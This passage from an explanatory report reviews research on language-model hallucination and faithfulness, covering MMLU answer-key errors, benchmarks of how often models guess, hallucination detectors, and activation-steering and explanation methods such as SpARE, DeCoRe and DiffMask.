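|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | – | 38.6 | 55.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 43.3 | 50.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B | 36.1 | 55.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | – | 37.9 | 40.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Llama-2-13B | 42.3 | 44.6 |

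Among the 11 models in the full comparison, Zephyr came third for factuality and ninth for faithfulness. A model needs stored facts for factuality but often has to set them aside for faithfulness. Hong and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions improves faithfulness, sometimes at the expense of factuality. Their evidence for a trade-off is weak, because five of the seven further-trained models gained in faithfulness but only two of those five lost factuality.

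Larger models did better on both scores, and in three of four comparisons they gained more in factuality. This fits the idea that a larger model stores more facts and depends less on the text it is given. In the GPT-Neo family, though, the smallest model was the best at following instructions.

Both scores are crude, and less informative than the separate task results, because they average measures that don't mean the same thing. A model that guesses will get about half of true-or-false questions right and almost no open questions. The faithfulness score also includes ROUGE on XSum, which rewards a model for hallucinating details that also appear in the BBC journalists' summaries. Instruction tuning raised Mistral-7B's faithfulness score mainly through instruction-following and summarisation tasks, so part of the gain may only reflect summaries that match the reference better.

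### Errors in the answer key

Factuality tests also depend on the official answers being right. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked the answers in MMLU, one of the most widely used exams for language models. Students collected its multiple-choice questions from free online sources, covering 57 subjects from virology to law. The team, again mostly from Edinburgh, had 14 experts check 100 questions in each subject, or 5,700 in all.

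The experts first checked whether the question and the options were clear. If both were, they checked that exactly one option was correct and that it matched MMLU's answer, consulting the original source where they could find it. Some faults came from careless copying. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. In a logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although the two mean the same thing.

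More than 9 per cent of the checked questions had an error. After allowing for the different sizes of the subjects, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 per cent of the questions in the whole exam had errors. In virology, 57 per cent of the questions had an error, and about a third had the wrong official answer. Three annotators who judged the same questions in five of the worst subjects agreed well, though less closely in virology than in logic or chemistry.

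Removing the faulty questions raised the ten models' virology scores from between 0.55 and 0.60 to between 0.86 and 0.93. The changes in ranking are less convincing. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first, but the original ranking covered dozens of models and the new one only ten. Among those ten, it started eighth. The best and worst models also differed by only three correct answers, with 40 and 37 out of the 43 remaining questions. GPT-4's reported fall on human sexuality, from 0.91 to 0.43, is too large to come from dropping a minority of the questions, and probably reflects a difference in how the two sets of answers were collected or marked.

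The faulty questions may also help detect memorisation. A model that answers from subject knowledge should disagree with a wrong answer key, yet in law and logic some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues saw this as possible evidence that the models' training data included the questions and answers. Another explanation is that some of these questions were only badly worded, and a model could still work out the intended answer.

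The team hoped that language models could find such errors automatically, but the results were poor. Claude 3 Opus, given relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, caught 83 per cent of the faulty questions but also flagged many sound ones.

### How often models guess in late 2026

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones know far more. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining does not lower it. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

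A year later the top net score was 67, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rise is not due to easier questions, since Artificial Analysis had removed those that most models could answer. Memorisation of the published questions does not seem to explain it either, because 86 models scored almost the same on these as on the private ones.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct:

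hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of questions correctly, the highest share of any model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude's net score of 67 implies that it got about 12 per cent wrong, so it guessed on more than half of the 21 per cent it could not answer correctly. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had a hallucination rate of only 4 per cent, so the model with the most correct answers was not the one that guessed least.

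A low rate is not enough to make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would score zero. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent. Suppose a cautious model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 4 per cent. It gives 2 wrong answers, compared with 12 for Claude Fable 5.2, but also 29 fewer right ones. The cautious model is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true for medical or legal questions but is unlikely for trivia questions.

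These figures measure only factuality. The benchmark supplies no documents, so a model with a low hallucination rate could still answer from memory rather than from a rulebook it was given.

### Whether detectors work on every kind of error

Tests published in 2026 show that automatic hallucination detectors that work on one kind of error do not reliably work on another. One common method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. If five of ten answers give 2008 as the year the Informatics Forum opened and five give 2009, the disagreement, measured as entropy (−Σ p log p), is 0.69. If all ten give 2009, which is wrong, the entropy is zero and the detector does not flag the error.

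To test how much this matters, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded each question, varied the instructions and sampling settings, and sorted wrong answers into three groups. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a *semantic illusion*. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a *confabulation*. If none did but the model sometimes expressed doubt, they counted the error as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination.

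They then re-tested 14 published methods on two models. The detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error, although readers hardly need a detector for uncertainty that is already explicit in the output. Methods for correcting errors worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which often persisted even when the model received outside information. Of 24 surveyed researchers who had published on hallucination, 23 thought the field should distinguish it from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

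The distinction between the two confident errors is less firm. Testing more rewordings can change an error's classification from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. For a typical semantic illusion, the model answered correctly on only about one rewording in six or eight. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses rather than knowledge the model had failed to retrieve.

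In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, including summaries, mathematics, computer code and the use of software tools. They excluded refusals, so a detector could not score well just by recognising them. The detectors' ranking depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers. Asking a model for its confidence worked well in some settings and badly in others. GPT-4o-mini labelled which answers were hallucinated, so its errors affect all the results.

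Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. For example, a detector that checks claims against real-world facts will miss details that are true but unfaithful to the source. The scoring method also matters. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) scored the words each person marked as hallucinated in a passage against those marked by the majority of the other annotators. The average score was 0.29 when the marks had to match exactly and 0.65 when partial overlap counted.

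Kim and colleagues found that a model's internal signals were more informative about confabulations than its words were. In the wider comparison by Li and colleagues, detectors with access to a model's activations achieved the best results but did not consistently beat those that could read only its output. Edinburgh researchers have used activations for a narrower task, detecting when a model's memory conflicts with the text it has been given.

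## Steering a model's use of memory and context from the inside

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) found that a conflict between a model's memory and a document can be detected in the model's activations, and that editing the activations with their method, SpARE, can change which source the model follows. Five of the nine authors were at Edinburgh, including Pasquale Minervini.

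In one of their examples, a passage states that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wrote the song "Shake It Off". The researchers gave Llama2-7B the same prompt twice, asking who wrote the song. The model output "Geoffrey Hinton" when they steered it towards the passage and "Taylor Swift" when they steered it towards its memory.

### Detecting a conflict

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a token's list of numbers instead of replacing the list. The running total is the *residual stream*:

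h(next layer) = h + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward part works on one token at a time. The model chooses the first word of its answer using the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, so Zhao and colleagues looked for the conflict there.

The researchers gave the models questions with two kinds of passage, one that agreed with what the model had memorised and one that contradicted it. For each layer, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the layer's activations into a probability of a conflict. They tested the probes on questions not in the training set and measured the chance that a probe scores a random conflict higher than a random case of agreement, which is 0.5 for guessing.

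In both Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B, the probes became more accurate from the first layer to the middle layers and less accurate after that. A likely reason is that the early layers have not yet combined the passage, the question and the stored answer, while the late layers mainly prepare the next word. Zhao and colleagues infer only that the attention and feed-forward parts add no further sign of conflict after the middle layers, because the decline was sharpest in the outputs of those parts.

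The probe may be detecting passages that read oddly rather than conflicts with the model's memory. The passages come from NQSwap, whose swapped answers can produce strange text. In one passage, the baseball player "known as the Wizard of Oz" is Addie Horton instead of Ozzie Smith. A good control would be altered passages about facts the model never learned, which would read just as oddly but would not conflict with its memory.

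### Sparse autoencoders

Knowing that there is a conflict doesn't show which activations to change. Each number in the residual stream contributes to many unrelated things, so changing one of them can have side effects. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small, separately trained network that tries to untangle them. For Llama3-8B, it converts the 4,096 numbers at one point in the stream into a list of 131,072, nearly all of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that list:

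z = σ(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Here h is the original list and ĥ is the reconstruction. W, b and c are learned, and σ is a function whose output is never negative. Each zᵢ measures how active one *feature* is, and fᵢ is that feature's direction in the residual stream. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping most of the zᵢ at zero. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

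Other groups had published autoencoders for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B. Zhao and colleagues trained their own for Llama2-7B on 10 billion tokens, which took about 300 hours per layer on a high-end graphics processor.

### How SpARE edits the activations

The researchers first gave a model questions with passages that contradicted its memory, and sorted the results by whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. They took the activations at the last token of each prompt, ran them through the autoencoder and averaged the features in each group, for which about 128 examples were enough.

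They then ranked the features by *mutual information*, which measures how much a feature's activity reveals about which source the model used:

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z)P(y))]

Suppose a feature is active in 80 of 100 answers from memory and in 20 of 100 answers from the passage. Its mutual information with the choice of source is about 0.19. If it were active in half of each group, its mutual information would be zero, because its activity would not help predict the source. Zhao and colleagues kept the highest-ranked features in each layer and divided them into context features, which were more active on average when the model followed the passage, and memory features, which were more active when it did not. For Gemma2-9B, this left about 400 of nearly 800,000 features across six layers.

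To steer a model towards memory, SpARE subtracts context features and adds memory features. Let Cᵢ be the average activity of context feature i when the model follows the passage, and Mᵢ the average activity of memory feature i when it follows memory. Both are zero for features outside the relevant set. The edit is:

removed: zᵢ⁻ = min(zᵢ, Cᵢ)

added: zᵢ⁺ = max(Mᵢ − zᵢ, 0)

h′ = h + α Σᵢ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻) fᵢ

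The number α sets the strength of the edit. To steer towards the passage instead, the two sets of features change places.

For example, suppose context feature 1 has an average of 4 and memory feature 2 has an average of 3. On a new question, their activities are 5 and 1. SpARE removes min(5, 4) = 4 of feature 1 and adds max(3 − 1, 0) = 2 of feature 2. With α = 1, the result is h′ = h − 4f₁ + 2f₂, which leaves feature 1 at about 1 and feature 2 at about 3. If feature 2 had already been at 3 or more, SpARE would have added none of it.

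In practice the researchers set α between 1.8 and 3, so the edits go well beyond these limits. With α = 2, feature 1 in the example would end up at 5 − 8 = −3, a value that the autoencoder can't produce. This is one reason SpARE edits the residual stream directly instead of changing the features and rebuilding the stream from them. The other reason is that the reconstruction is imperfect, and replacing the original stream with it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

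SpARE makes its edit only at the last token of the prompt, in four layers of the Llama models and six of Gemma.

### Results on two sets of conflicting passages

Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on NQSwap and on Macnoise, another set of questions whose passages support a false answer. Each prompt contained three solved examples in which the passage and the model's memory agreed, so the examples showed the answer format without suggesting which source to follow.

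The researchers compared SpARE with three methods that edit activations without an autoencoder. TaskVec replaces the residual stream at one layer with an average taken from earlier examples. ActAdd adds the average activations for one behaviour and subtracts those for the other. The third is spectral editing, an Edinburgh method described below.

Two other methods use *contrastive decoding*, which compares two sets of predictions and exaggerates the difference. CAD runs the model with and without the passage and favours words that the passage makes more likely or, if the aim is to use memory, less likely. DoLa compares predictions from the last layer with those from an earlier one. The team also tried changing the solved examples to show the desired choice between conflicting sources.

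The table gives the percentage of NQSwap answers that matched the chosen source.

| Method | Memory: Llama2-7B | Memory: Llama3-8B | Memory: Gemma2-9B | Passage: Llama2-7B | Passage: Llama3-8B | Passage: Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.2 | 26.6 | 26.3 | 41.7 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| TaskVec | 24.9 | 24.2 | 29.9 | 38.3 | 41.9 | 45.5 |
| ActAdd | 31.4 | 37.9 | 27.7 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 46.9 |
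| Spectral editing, linear | 23.7 | 21.0 | 24.4 | 47.7 | 43.6 | 53.0 |
| Spectral editing, non-linear | 16.7 | 13.6 | 23.8 | 48.0 | 57.1 | 61.5 |
| DoLa | 16.5 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 33.5 | 44.3 | 15.9 |
| CAD | 31.2 | 33.7 | 41.2 | 54.7 | 65.7 | 63.1 |
| Changed examples | 31.7 | 43.7 | 43.1 | 63.3 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| SpARE | 43.8 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 69.3 | 77.7 | 73.8 |

SpARE also came first in all six comparisons on Macnoise. Zhao and colleagues put its advantage at about 10 per cent over other steering methods and 15 per cent over contrastive decoding. On a simple average over all 12 comparisons, SpARE led the best rival steering method in each by 11.6 percentage points, and led CAD, which always beat DoLa, by 10.9 points. The 10 per cent figure is therefore about right, but the 15 per cent figure looks high.

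Changing the examples in the prompt was the simplest alternative to SpARE and the strongest on NQSwap. It came within about six points of SpARE in five of the six comparisons, and within one point for Gemma steered towards memory. It was much less dependable on Macnoise, where examples of following the passage reduced how often Llama3-8B followed it from 69.4 to 51.8 per cent of answers. SpARE raised the figure to 92.2 per cent.

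All the methods had more trouble making models use their memory than making them use the context. SpARE never achieved this for half the questions on either dataset, and on Macnoise the best figure was 35.5 per cent. This matters because one of the main reasons to want such control is to make a model ignore a false document.

The edit had to both add the desired features and remove the unwanted ones. The models did worse than without steering when the team only added features, and gave neither the passage's answer nor the memorised one when the team only removed them.

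There is also some evidence that SpARE works by reproducing what the model does naturally. When Llama3-8B follows a passage without steering, a few numbers in its residual stream become much larger than the rest from about layer 19 onwards. Steering the model towards the passage at layer 15 produced the same pattern, and steering it towards memory weakened the pattern. Zhao and colleagues don't know why the pattern occurs.

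### Spectral editing and alignment

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, developed the spectral editing method in the table. Several of them, including Shay Cohen at Edinburgh, had also worked on hallucination in summaries. Their method uses examples of good and bad output, such as truthful and hallucinated answers, to find the directions in which the model's ordinary activations vary with each kind.

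The edit replaces an activation h with its projection UUᵀh, where the columns of the matrix U are the directions most closely associated with truthful answers. This keeps the part of h that lies along those directions and discards the rest. For example, if h is (3, 4) and only the first axis is associated with truthful answers, the projection is (3, 0). A second projection reduces the part along directions associated with hallucination. The non-linear version first transforms the activations, so that it can separate good from bad examples even when no straight direction does.

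They tested the linear version on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It raised the share of questions for which the chat version of Llama2-7B picked the true answer from 37.0 to 39.4 per cent, a gain of about 20 answers, and increased the running time by less than 4 per cent. The non-linear version raised the same model's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 43.0 to 56.2 per cent. As few as 25 examples produced a noticeable improvement, and the edits did not harm the models' mathematics or common-sense reasoning.

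The "alignment" in the title means truthfulness and fairness in short answers. People do want these from a model, but neither test involves a model pursuing an aim over many steps or accepting correction, which are central to alignment as AISI defines it. The method also needs examples of the bad behaviour, which are easy to supply for common misconceptions but much harder for a misaligned aim that nobody has noticed.

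Spectral editing did badly when Zhao and colleagues used it to steer models towards their memory. The non-linear version cut Llama3-8B's score on NQSwap from 26.6 to 13.6 per cent, though it helped all three models follow the passage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind disturb unrelated things because they edit the tangled activations directly. But the researchers also had to adapt spectral editing to a task it was not designed for.

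### DeCoRe: comparing a model with an impaired copy

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes a copy of the model worse at reading and uses that copy's output as a guide to what the model should avoid. Aryo Gema, an Edinburgh doctoral student, led the work during an internship at the drug company AstraZeneca. Minervini and Beatrice Alex were among the Edinburgh co-authors.

The attention part of each layer consists of many *heads*, each of which moves a different kind of information between tokens. Earlier researchers had found that a few of them, called retrieval heads, copy relevant details out of a long text. They found these by hiding a sentence in a long document, asking about it, and measuring how often each head copied the right words. DeCoRe sets the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero in the copy. It then combines the two models' predictions for each next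 token x:

p(x) ∝ exp[(1 + α) log p_base(x) − α log p_masked(x)]

This raises the probability of words that depend on retrieval and lowers the probability of words the impaired copy would have produced anyway. The weight α is the entropy of the original model's prediction, so the copy has more influence when the original is less certain.

One of their examples is the question of which London football club first won the Champions League, accompanied by a passage that says it was Chelsea. To use invented percentages, suppose the original model gives Chelsea 40 per cent, Arsenal 50 and Fulham 10, while the impaired copy gives them 20, 70 and 10. The original's entropy is 0.94. After the comparison, Chelsea has about 62 per cent, Arsenal 30 and Fulham 8, so the answer changes from wrong to right. If the original model had been almost certain of Arsenal, however, its entropy would have been close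 to zero and the copy would have had almost no effect, so the method is least able to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B-Instruct. CAD, which compares the model with itself without the passage, is again the main rival.

| Test | Original | CAD | DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of XSum summaries | 47.6 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| MemoTrap, average over task types | 65.9 | 76.6 | 74.1 |
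| Questions with a genuine passage (NQ-Open) | 69.7 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| Questions with an altered passage (NQ-Swap) | 60.6 | 74.2 | 66.1 |
| Prompts with every instruction followed (IFEval) | 70.2 | – | 68.4 |

DeCoRe clearly outperformed the original model on summaries and MemoTrap. On the altered passages, where memory and context conflict, it gained less than half as much as CAD. It made the smaller model slightly worse at following instructions such as "write in more than 400 words", although Gema and colleagues describe it as improving the original models on every task.

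DeCoRe handled irrelevant text better than CAD. The team gave the model ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. When that document came ninth, the model answered 45.4 per cent of questions correctly with DeCoRe and 29.3 per cent with CAD. This test is closer to how a company's search system works, since it usually retrieves several documents and not all are useful.

DeCoRe also helped when the model had to reason step by step from several passages. In their 2024 preprint, Gema and colleagues report that accuracy on such questions rose from 69.8 to 74.5 per cent. Without passages, accuracy fell slightly, from 14.6 to 13.9 per cent. DeCoRe made little difference to simple recall of facts, probably because the heads it disables are mainly involved in copying from the text. It also has to run a second model for every token, which SpARE does not.

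### Does SpARE edit the right features?

SpARE may use far more features than necessary for Gemma, even though its 400 are a tiny share of the total. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the context features one at a time in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (September 2026). In two of Gemma's layers, some single features corrected more answers than SpARE's whole set for that layer. The best feature in layer 30 ranked fairly low on mutual information, so a method that selects features by that measure has to include many weaker ones to reach it.

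Mutual information measures association, not influence. Suppose an early feature activates two later ones, and only one of those affects the answer. Both will be active whenever the model follows the passage, so both will rank highly, but adding the one that doesn't affect the answer only introduces noise.

Zhang and colleagues' method, KPI, tests influence directly by strengthening each of the ten highest-ranked context features in a layer and recording which other features in that layer and later ones increase most. Features that many others activate are likely to be important. KPI then finds the layer whose leading feature corrects the most answers, and steers a few of the leading features in that layer and the layers before it. For Gemma on Macnoise, it added only eight features, without removing anything.

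The researchers tested both methods on sets of 200 questions that the model had originally answered from memory despite a contradictory passage. They counted a success when the answer changed to the one in the passage. KPI beat SpARE in all six combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18 per cent, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of this comes from Gemma on Macnoise, where KPI scored 75.8 per cent and SpARE 43.0, a gap they attribute to SpARE's choice of layers. For Llama-3.1-8B on NQSwap, the gap was only 1.8 points.

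The side effects are stronger evidence against SpARE. The next table gives accuracy with features and settings chosen on NQSwap.

| Test | Llama3-8B: none | SpARE | KPI | Gemma2-9B: none | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contradicts memory, model had ignored it | 0.3 | 68.8 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| Passage agrees with memory | 99.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
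| FaithEval, longer invented passages | 51.7 | 22.4 | 58.1 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 38.2 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 62.6 | 55.4 | 61.6 |

When the passage and Gemma's memory agreed, steering towards the passage with SpARE made the model get nearly a quarter of the questions wrong, although it should have changed nothing. FaithEval also scores models on following the passage, yet SpARE more than halved Llama3-8B's score on it. Either the selected features do not simply represent "use the passage", or the edit is strong enough to damage other parts of the calculation. Zhao and colleagues had found that SpARE did little harm when it steered models towards the source they were already using, but they tested this only on passages that contradicted memory.

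KPI did less harm, but it still lowered Llama3-8B's score on the school mathematics problems by about five points. Zhang and colleagues tested only steering towards the passage, so their results don't show whether a few well-chosen features could also make a model rely on memory, which is harder.

A paper from another group, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), also reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores works poorly, but its seemingly opposite remedy is to add features whose directions resemble those already chosen. This is compatible with the work of Zhang and colleagues, who also found that features in neighbouring layers with directions similar to their best feature steered the model well. Both results suggest that the number of features matters less than how researchers choose them.

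### Steering that produces more hallucinations

An edit can also appear to work because researchers measured the wrong thing. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (ICML 2026), Vicentino studied features that indicate whether a model knows about the person or thing in a question. The aim was to use them for calibration, so that the model would answer when it knew and decline otherwise.

In Qwen3.6-27B, the best single feature distinguished known from unknown subjects fairly well, scoring 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. An ordinary probe scored 0.89, but the difference was not statistically significant. Changing the single feature did not affect when the model declined to answer. Switching off 200 features had a large effect, far larger than switching off 200 random ones. This would normally be good evidence that the researcher had found the right mechanism.

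Vicentino then had Claude check the answers. For subjects that the model was supposed to know, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62 to 77 per cent after the edit, and the share of right answers had fallen from 8 per cent to zero. The model was answering more often, but the additional answers were made up. Counting only refusals would have missed this harm, though the test is unusual because the model was rarely right even before the edit.

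SpARE's main results are less open to this objection, because Zhao and colleagues checked whether the model gave the specific answer they wanted. Their test of removing features without adding any is a closer parallel, since it also changed the model's behaviour dramatically but left the model unable to give either answer.

### Deciding which source to trust

SpARE can steer a model towards the passage or towards its memory, but someone has to choose which. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the passage reports that Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. When asked for a notable award, the model gives the Nobel Prize if steered towards the passage and the older Turing Award if steered towards memory. The passage is more up to date than the model's memory in this example, but false in the "Shake It Off" example. The probe can't distinguish the two cases because it was trained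 only to detect whether the passage and memory disagree.

A probe could still be useful for deciding when to steer. Much of the damage in Zhang and colleagues' tests came from steering when there was no conflict, and a reliable probe could prevent that. It would first have to work on ordinary documents, where conflicts are rarer and less obvious than a swapped name. If 1 passage in 100 contained a conflict, a probe that wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the other passages would still raise more false alarms than correct ones.

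Zhao and colleagues suggest that another model could judge which source to rely on, and acknowledge that each may be only partly right. For example, a report may be correct about a company's sales and wrong about its founder. SpARE edits the activations once, before the first word of the answer, and all its tests have answers of a few words, so they don't show whether the effect would last through a long answer, or whether a model could follow the report on one point and its memory on another.

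The method is easier to justify when the right source is known in advance. An employee who asks about the staff rulebook wants to know what it says, so a company could always steer its assistant towards the document to counter the attestation bias. For most other questions, telling the user that the document conflicts with the model's memory may be more useful than silently choosing between them.

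## Testing whether an explanation shows what the model used

Someone who gets an answer from a model may want to know which parts of the input the model used. An explanation can be *plausible*, meaning that people find it convincing, without being *faithful*, meaning that it shows what the model used. In the earlier loan example, low income was a plausible reason for the rejection, but the program had used the postcode.

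Comparing the words an explanation picks out with the words people mark as important tests only whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model, as De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* The comparison also fails when the model doesn't work as a person would, which is when an explanation would be most useful. Their method, DiffMask, tests explanations against the model's behaviour. Three of the four authors, including Ivan Titov, were at both Edinburgh and Amsterdam, and Titov still lists professorships at both.

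### Erasing the input

DiffMask builds on an older idea called *erasure*. If a model still classifies a film review as positive after someone deletes a word, it did not need that word. Erasure looks for the smallest set of words that preserves the output. A 25-word review has 2²⁵ subsets, or about 34 million, and testing each one means running the model again.

Erasure can also give the wrong explanation. Suppose a network has to decide whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s, and the answer is yes. A single 8 gives the same answer, so erasure keeps one 8 and discards everything else. But the network had to count all the 8s and 1s to get the answer. De Cao and colleagues call this *hindsight bias*, because only someone who already knows the answer can tell that the other digits are unnecessary.

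DiffMask replaces the search with a small network, the interpreter, which reads the model's activations. At each layer k, the interpreter gives each word i a vote vᵢ of 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it. A single vote to drop is enough:

zᵢ = vᵢ⁽⁰⁾ × vᵢ⁽¹⁾ × … × vᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word, l is the highest layer the interpreter may read, and b is a learned list that takes the place of every dropped word. The model then runs again on the masked input x̂. Training looks for the interpreter and the b that

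minimise the number of words with zᵢ ≠ 0, subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m

where y is the model's original output, ŷ is its output on the masked input, D measures the difference between them and m is the largest difference allowed. In practice, the interpreter minimises the number of kept words plus λ(D − m), and the penalty λ grows while the difference is too large.

De Cao and colleagues set m, the limit on D, to 0.5 for classifying reviews, which still allows large changes in the model's predictions. If there were only two labels and the model originally gave "positive" 90 per cent, a masked input that reduced this to 50 per cent would have a D of 0.37 and would pass. They therefore also checked how well the model performed on masked inputs.

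A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 is hard to train because training relies on small changes having small effects. During training, the interpreter instead draws each gate at random from a range between 0 and 1, with some probability of drawing exactly 0. The exact 0 matters because even a gate of 0.01 would let some information about the word through. A word's final score is the probability that its gate is not 0.

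Training one interpreter on the whole dataset reduces the compute needed to explain a new input, because the interpreter predicts the explanation instead of searching for it. It also counters hindsight bias, because the interpreter has to choose what to keep from the activations at a given layer, using a rule that works for thousands of inputs. If those activations don't yet distinguish the relevant digits from the others, the interpreter has to keep them all. When the researchers instead fitted the gates and b to a single example, DiffMask dropped every activation in every layer, because b alone could encode the answer for that example.

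### A task with a known right answer

To test whether DiffMask gives the right explanation, De Cao and colleagues built a network whose workings they could infer. The network received up to ten digits and a query naming two of them, and had to decide whether the first appeared more often than the second. It was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

The network's first layer processed each digit separately, so it could not count. A plot of its activations showed the digits in the query cleanly separated from the rest. The second layer must therefore have done the counting, and the right explanation gives equal weight to every digit in the query and none to the others.

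The team measured how far each method's explanations were from this one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). DiffMask scored 0.00, while exact erasure and integrated gradients both scored 0.27. Integrated gradients is a popular method that adds up the output's sensitivity as the input changes from blank to its real value. Two methods that add noise to the input instead of deleting parts of it scored 0.18 and 0.24, although the team used its own versions of these. All of these scores come from one tiny network designed to be easy to understand.

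### Film reviews and questions about a passage

The team then applied DiffMask to BERT, a Google language model widely used by researchers at the time. A 12-layer BERT classified film reviews as well with 46 per cent of the words masked as it did with the full text, scoring 38.3 compared with 37.9 on a measure that combines precision and recall. DiffMask usually kept adjectives and nouns and dropped punctuation and pronouns.

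In one example, a 24-layer BERT answered a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl, using a passage that names both teams' practice grounds and hotels. Erasure dropped the question and kept little except the answer, "Stanford University". DiffMask kept the question, the words about practising and all the places that could have been the answer. It could rule out the Broncos' hotel only from the activations of layers 13 to 16. The model seems to eliminate candidates gradually, which erasure can't reveal.

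The evidence that DiffMask's explanations of BERT's answers are faithful is weaker than in the counting task. Preserving the model's output shows that the remaining words are sufficient, but erasure does this too. Nobody knows the right explanation for BERT's answers, so the case for DiffMask rests on the counting task and on how plausible its explanations look.

A general objection to masking is that a model trained on complete sentences may behave oddly when words are missing. A changed answer may therefore show that the input confused the model, not that the model had used the missing word. De Cao and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients did badly on real text partly because its blank is a list of zeros, which is not neutral for a language model. DiffMask's learned replacement b is meant to reduce this problem, but training chooses b to preserve the output, so b may supply information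 that a real gap would not.

Masking can also make a word seem unused when the model does use it. BERT was originally trained largely to fill in missing words, so it can restore a preposition from the words around it. DiffMask drops prepositions early, but BERT may still use them.

### How easily a probe can extract information

Probes read the activations without changing the text, so they avoid the problem of unnatural inputs. However, an accurate probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding something the model represents.

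Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed that a probe can accurately predict even random labels from ELMo, an earlier language model. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and another to predict a label they had assigned to the word at random. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7 per cent for parts of speech and 96.3 per cent for random labels. That layer mostly identifies the word, so a large probe can memorise the random label for each one. Parts of speech are harder to memorise because they can depend on the sentence, as with "run", which may be a noun or a verb.

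Voita and Titov proposed measuring *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to compress the next block, and they repeat this with more data each time:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, labels so far)

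K is the number of possible labels. If the activations have a simple pattern, the probe learns it from a few examples and saves bits early on. With 45 parts of speech and 950,028 words, sending the labels uncompressed would take about 5.2 million bits. The probe reduced this to about 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones, so description length correctly showed that the real labels were easier to extract. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy favoured the wrong task in eight, while description length was right in all ten.

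Like mutual information, description length doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Voita did a PhD at Edinburgh and worked at Meta until 2024.

### Explanations that models write themselves

Current language models often write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before giving an answer. This tends to improve their answers and looks like an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. About a quarter of the papers they surveyed treated chain of thought as a way to interpret a model.

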